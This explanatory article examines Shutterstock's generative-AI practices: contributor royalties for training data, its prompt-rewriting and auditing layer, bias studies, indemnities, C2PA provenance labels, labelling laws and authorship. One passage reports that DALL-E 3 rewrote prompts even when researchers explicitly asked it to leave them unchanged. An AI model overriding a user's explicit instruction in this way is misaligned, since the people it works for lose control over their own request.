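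Getty promised in September 2023 to pay contributors for any work it included in its generator's training set. Fourteen months later, Alex (2024) complained in *Where's the Pay, iStock?* that nothing had arrived. His first payment came the following month through iStock, Getty's cheaper marketplace. He reported in Brutally Honest Microstock's *December 2024 Brutally Honest Earnings Report* (2024) that it was $4.43. He thought this was a monthly payment until a reader pointed out that it covered a whole year.

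Here is what he received from each company for AI training in 2024:

| Marketplace | Payment | Files | Per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | $418 | 6,126 | 6.8 cents |
| Shutterstock | $116 | 14,924 | 0.8 cents |
| iStock (Getty) | $4.43 | 10,187 | 0.04 cents |

These are one man's results, and the three libraries don't hold the same files. Adobe's formula probably favours him, since his pictures sell well there. He also had about 3,000 clips at Pond5, a video marketplace that Shutterstock owns, and earned $251 from datasets there, or more than 8 cents a clip. The low figure for Shutterstock itself therefore covers only part of what the company pays.

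### Can small royalties become significant?

Sala told MIT Sloan Management Review that each transaction is very small, but that the revenue will be significant if generators grow to "billions of interactions every day". Artists' earnings depend on how much customers pay, since free experiments earn them nothing, and on how many other items share the money.

If $1 per image per year counts as significant, a photographer with 1,000 images would get $1,000 a year. To pay that on all 800 million items in its library from a 20% share, Shutterstock would need $4 billion a year in AI revenue. The part of its business that includes data licensing took in $92.9 million in the first three quarters of 2026, based on the company's figures for the first two quarters and secwatch.observer's for the third. That pace would bring in about $124 million for the full year. Even if the fund received 20% of all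 of it, contributors would get about 3 cents an item. The library also keeps growing, so revenue has to grow as fast to keep the payment per item from falling.

Her hope might come true for a few people with huge or unusual collections, but for the typical contributor, that revenue would have to grow roughly thirtyfold. Alex, whose AI income has risen every year since 2023, doesn't expect it to last. In Brutally Honest Microstock's *Microstock Hamster Wheel* (2026), he compares the money to "an early redundancy payment".

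Work made to order may offer artists more than the fund does. Shutterstock's sign-up page, *Turn your creativity into income*, now advertises a scheme called "Custom Content for AI". Artists describe what they have or could make, and Shutterstock notifies them when a request matches. The page gives no rates, but artists who receive a request at least know that the work is for AI and can turn it down.

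## How does Sala want generated images checked, labelled and credited?

Shutterstock puts what Sala calls a "middle layer" between the customer and the image generator. She told Today in Tech in late 2025 that this layer monitors each prompt, cleans it and rewrites it to reduce risk. Shutterstock then audits the generated image before the customer gets it.

Sala said that "safety is harder than generation" because the models amplify bias, can produce harmful pictures, and attract people who keep testing the safeguards. She said misuse was more common when the generator was free, and that designers and marketers mostly use it properly. She didn't say how many prompts the system rewrites, how many finished pictures fail the audit, or whether people or software do the auditing. Software probably does most of it, since Shutterstock (2023) acknowledged that it did not vet its customers' generated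 images "en masse".

### Does rewriting prompts reduce bias?

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, gave four generators 30 short prompts, nearly all occupations, such as "a doctor". They made about 50 images for each prompt with each model, roughly 6,000 in all, and sorted them by hand into men and women. For "a CEO", two versions of Stable Diffusion produced only men, and Meta's Emu produced 98% men. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced 78% women for that prompt, and mostly women for 28 of the 30 prompts.

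OpenAI's system was rewriting every prompt. It turned the prompt "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat, standing in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added a request to leave the prompt alone, the system still rewrote it, describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

Whether this counts as a success depends on the target. Hammad and Sowah tested whether the images departed from an even split, but they also asked whether generators should match the real proportions instead. DALL-E 3 overshot both targets for pilots, as 73% of the pilots it generated were women, compared with 5.8% in the survey they cite.

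They couldn't turn the rewriting off, so their test doesn't show what DALL-E 3 would have drawn without it. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, came closer to isolating the effect. They gave five models a plain prompt and then one that explicitly asked for diversity. This is the share of women among the CEOs:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for diversity |
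|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70% | 100% |
| Imagen 4.0 (Google) | 50% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 60% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% | 100% |

Each figure is based on about ten pictures, so FLUX's fall may be due to chance. Grok-2's swing from no women to only women almost certainly isn't. DALL-E 3's "plain" result presumably includes the effect of OpenAI's own prompt rewriting.

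Neither team tested Shutterstock's layer, but their results suggest that an instruction that works well on one model can overshoot on another. Because Shutterstock offers several models, it would have to test its rewriting on each one, and again whenever a developer updates one.

Checking each picture before delivery won't catch this problem, just as reviewing uploads one at a time doesn't correct a slant in the library. Sala told AI for Good in 2023 about bias audits of whole models, which are the right kind of check, but Shutterstock doesn't seem to have published the results. She acknowledged to Today in Tech that commercial models still had bias problems.

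### Whom does "commercially safe" protect?

Sala told MIT Sloan Management Review that "commercially safe" means several things at Shutterstock. The company blocks attempts to generate violent or otherwise unsafe pictures and gives customers a licence for the pictures they generate. If a customer needs full protection, a human reviewer checks the picture for copyrighted work, trademarks and protected landmarks. Shutterstock then offers an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's legal losses if someone claims the picture infringes their rights.

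In 2023, Shutterstock began offering the full indemnity to enterprise customers who requested it. It had first tried the indemnity that May on an image for a technology company's developer conference, and then on images for a cable network's television series. Under TRUST, the company's 2023 AI principles, every licence for a generated image also came with a narrower protection against claims over how the model was trained. Shutterstock still offered the full indemnity in June 2026.

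Jeff Cunning, a vice president of product, said in 2023 that customers could use the images "without worrying about copyright infringement or ethical issues". An indemnity can relieve customers' worry about copyright, but it does little about the ethical issues. Suppose an advertising agency generates an image of a lighthouse that closely resembles a photographer's picture, and she sues. Shutterstock has promised to protect the agency, so the indemnity works against the photographer. She gains only if the reviewer notices the resemblance first, which is unlikely if her picture was never in Shutterstock's library.

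The indemnity also doesn't protect people who are misled by a generated image. A realistic fake photograph of a flood may infringe nobody's rights and pass review. The content filters give the public some protection against violent and sexual pictures, but Sala relies mainly on labels to protect them against deception.

### How a provenance label works

The simplest label is a line of text in the image file's metadata, which is stored separately from the pixels. *Midjourney and Shutterstock AI sign up*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, announced that Shutterstock would use a standard metadata field to mark images as AI-generated. Google planned to read the field and show a notice in its search results.

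Anyone with the right software can change or delete that line. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, therefore wrote a standard for signed records. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe its main parts, which fit together roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a record of how the picture was made, including the tool it came from.
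2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image, which changes if anyone alters the image.
3. The company signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A digital certificate ties the key to the company.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry for the edit.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted companies. If someone has changed the picture or the record without signing again, the check fails.

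The signature reveals tampering, but it can't stop anyone from removing the whole record. Social media platforms often strip metadata automatically, to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A stripped picture has nothing left to check, so it looks just like one that never had a label.

There are two ways to recover a lost record. The generator can hide a watermark in the pixels, which software can detect later. Or a company can store a fingerprint, a code calculated from the picture's appearance, and match copies found elsewhere against it. Both methods work only if someone checks the image. In its 2023 announcements, Shutterstock promised signed metadata but didn't mention watermarks.

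Even an intact record describes only the file's history. A staged scene shot with a camera that signs its files will have a valid record, and a real photograph of a 2015 flood keeps its valid record when somebody posts it as yesterday's news. Sala rightly claims only that labels help people understand how content "was created or modified".

Labels were still uncommon in early 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marks and 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. They point out that many providers want to offer customers pictures with no sign of being artificial. Shutterstock sells to advertisers, so it probably faces the same pressure.

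Labels also work only if other companies' software can read them, which is a good reason for Sala's work on standards. The collaboration she chairs includes the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). She told MIT Sloan Management Review that it covers deepfakes, copyright infringement and watermarking. Shutterstock also joined the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group led by its rival Adobe that builds free tools for the C2PA standard. Common standards can set the format of a label, but platforms that strip metadata will still remove it.

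### Has Shutterstock kept its promises?

In July 2023 Shutterstock (2023) said it intended to build the C2PA standard into its generator. By November it said it was labelling all AI-generated content. It is less clear whether the company still does this, since its announcements of a platform launch in June 2026 and a subscription in July don't mention labels. Anyone could find out by downloading a picture from each generator and running it through a public C2PA checker.

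The ban on AI-generated uploads is better documented. Shutterstock repeats it in *Content Policy Updates*, a help page that was still online in mid-2026. The reasons given there are that ownership is unclear and that Shutterstock can't tell which model made a picture or whether the artists behind that model were paid. Adobe, by contrast, accepts AI-generated submissions if contributors tick a box to declare them.

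The collection also includes images from Shutterstock's own generator, so customers who want only human work still depend on accurate labels.

### What the law now requires

Sala told Today in Tech that California's AI Transparency Act would take effect on 1 January 2026. On 13 October 2025, before the interview appeared, the governor signed an amendment that moved the date to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

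California changed the Act again on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It must also be extremely difficult to remove, so an ordinary line of metadata would probably not qualify.

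Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, so most people will notice the disclosure only if their software displays it. According to Senator Josh Becker's office, large platforms must let users inspect this information from January 2027 (*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026).

The amendment also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California. Shutterstock offers other companies' models through its own service, so it may count as a provider for some and a licensee for others. A licensee who modifies a system so that it no longer complies has 96 hours after being notified to fix it or stop using it.

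In the European Union, providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the dates, both now past, as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law firm Cobalt says companies don't have to mark content that was circulating before August, so Shutterstock's older generated images may stay as they are.

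Sala welcomed the EU's AI Act in an interview with Mobile World Live, and she expects labelling rules to bring accountability. But the European rule is weaker than that suggests. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that it doesn't require a shared test of the marks or an independent audit. So a company can put a mark on every picture that rarely survives an upload, and outsiders may struggle to find out.

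### Who is the author?

Sala thinks generators let people who can't draw, like her, make pictures, and let professionals try out ideas before committing to a photo shoot. The generated pictures may never appear in the professionals' finished work.

She also wants copyright for artists who work seriously with the tools. She told Today in Tech that Shutterstock's studio artists can use hundreds of prompts to perfect one piece, and that the results look better than what a casual user gets from two prompts. She said that purely AI-generated works generally can't have copyright in the United States, but that Italy had recently adopted rules under which a human author can hold copyright in a work made with AI assistance.

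As Sala states them, the two rules don't conflict, because one covers works made purely by AI and the other covers works made with its help. The studio artist with hundreds of prompts falls in between, and she didn't explain how either country would treat that case. The number of prompts shouldn't settle it, because someone who uses 300 prompts to move a hand, change the light and redraw a face has a much better claim to have composed the picture than someone whose main contribution was choosing the best of 300 generated pictures.

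Her employer takes a harder line with contributors. In *Why was my content rejected as non licensable content*, Shutterstock tells them that writing a prompt doesn't entitle them to claim copyright in the picture, because the model draws on the work of many artists. It makes no exception for people who write hundreds of prompts. The policy may be partly practical, since reviewers can't verify how much effort went into an upload. But the reasoning also seems to rule out copyright claims by the studio artists Sala wants to protect.

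Shutterstock gives clearer credit when a customer uses AI to edit an existing photograph, for instance by extending the background. The original photographer receives the whole royalty, and the edited version doesn't enter the library, according to Shutterstock's FAQ for contributors.

Many photographers worry more about having work at all than about authorship. This Week Health's *The Last Stock Photographers Await Their Fate Under Generative AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes veteran photographers who fear that clients will switch to images that are cheaper, quicker and easier to control. Sala called artists' fear understandable and recommended education, access and ethical platforms. She expects generated and human work to coexist, much as mass-market and luxury fashion do. She told PetaPixel that photographers would keep a "vital role" because models depend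 on their pictures.

That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. AI models may need new photographs without needing as many photographers, and luxury fashion employs far fewer people than the mass market. In her own example, a client who tries out ideas without a test shoot also costs a photographer, a model and a stylist a day's pay.

### Aviation and air

MIT Sloan Management Review's hosts asked Sala when there is too much AI, and she said there never would be: "It's like saying 'How much is too much air?'" When they asked what she wished AI could do, she said she wanted more governance around it, "like in the aviation space", where safety comes first.

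The two answers are compatible, just as someone can want both a lot of flying and strict rules for aircraft. Air travel grew enormously while it became safer. But aviation safety relies heavily on outsiders. A regulator must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and independent investigators examine crashes and publish their findings. In the safety process Sala describes, Shutterstock itself writes the filters, audits the pictures and decides what to disclose about the failures.
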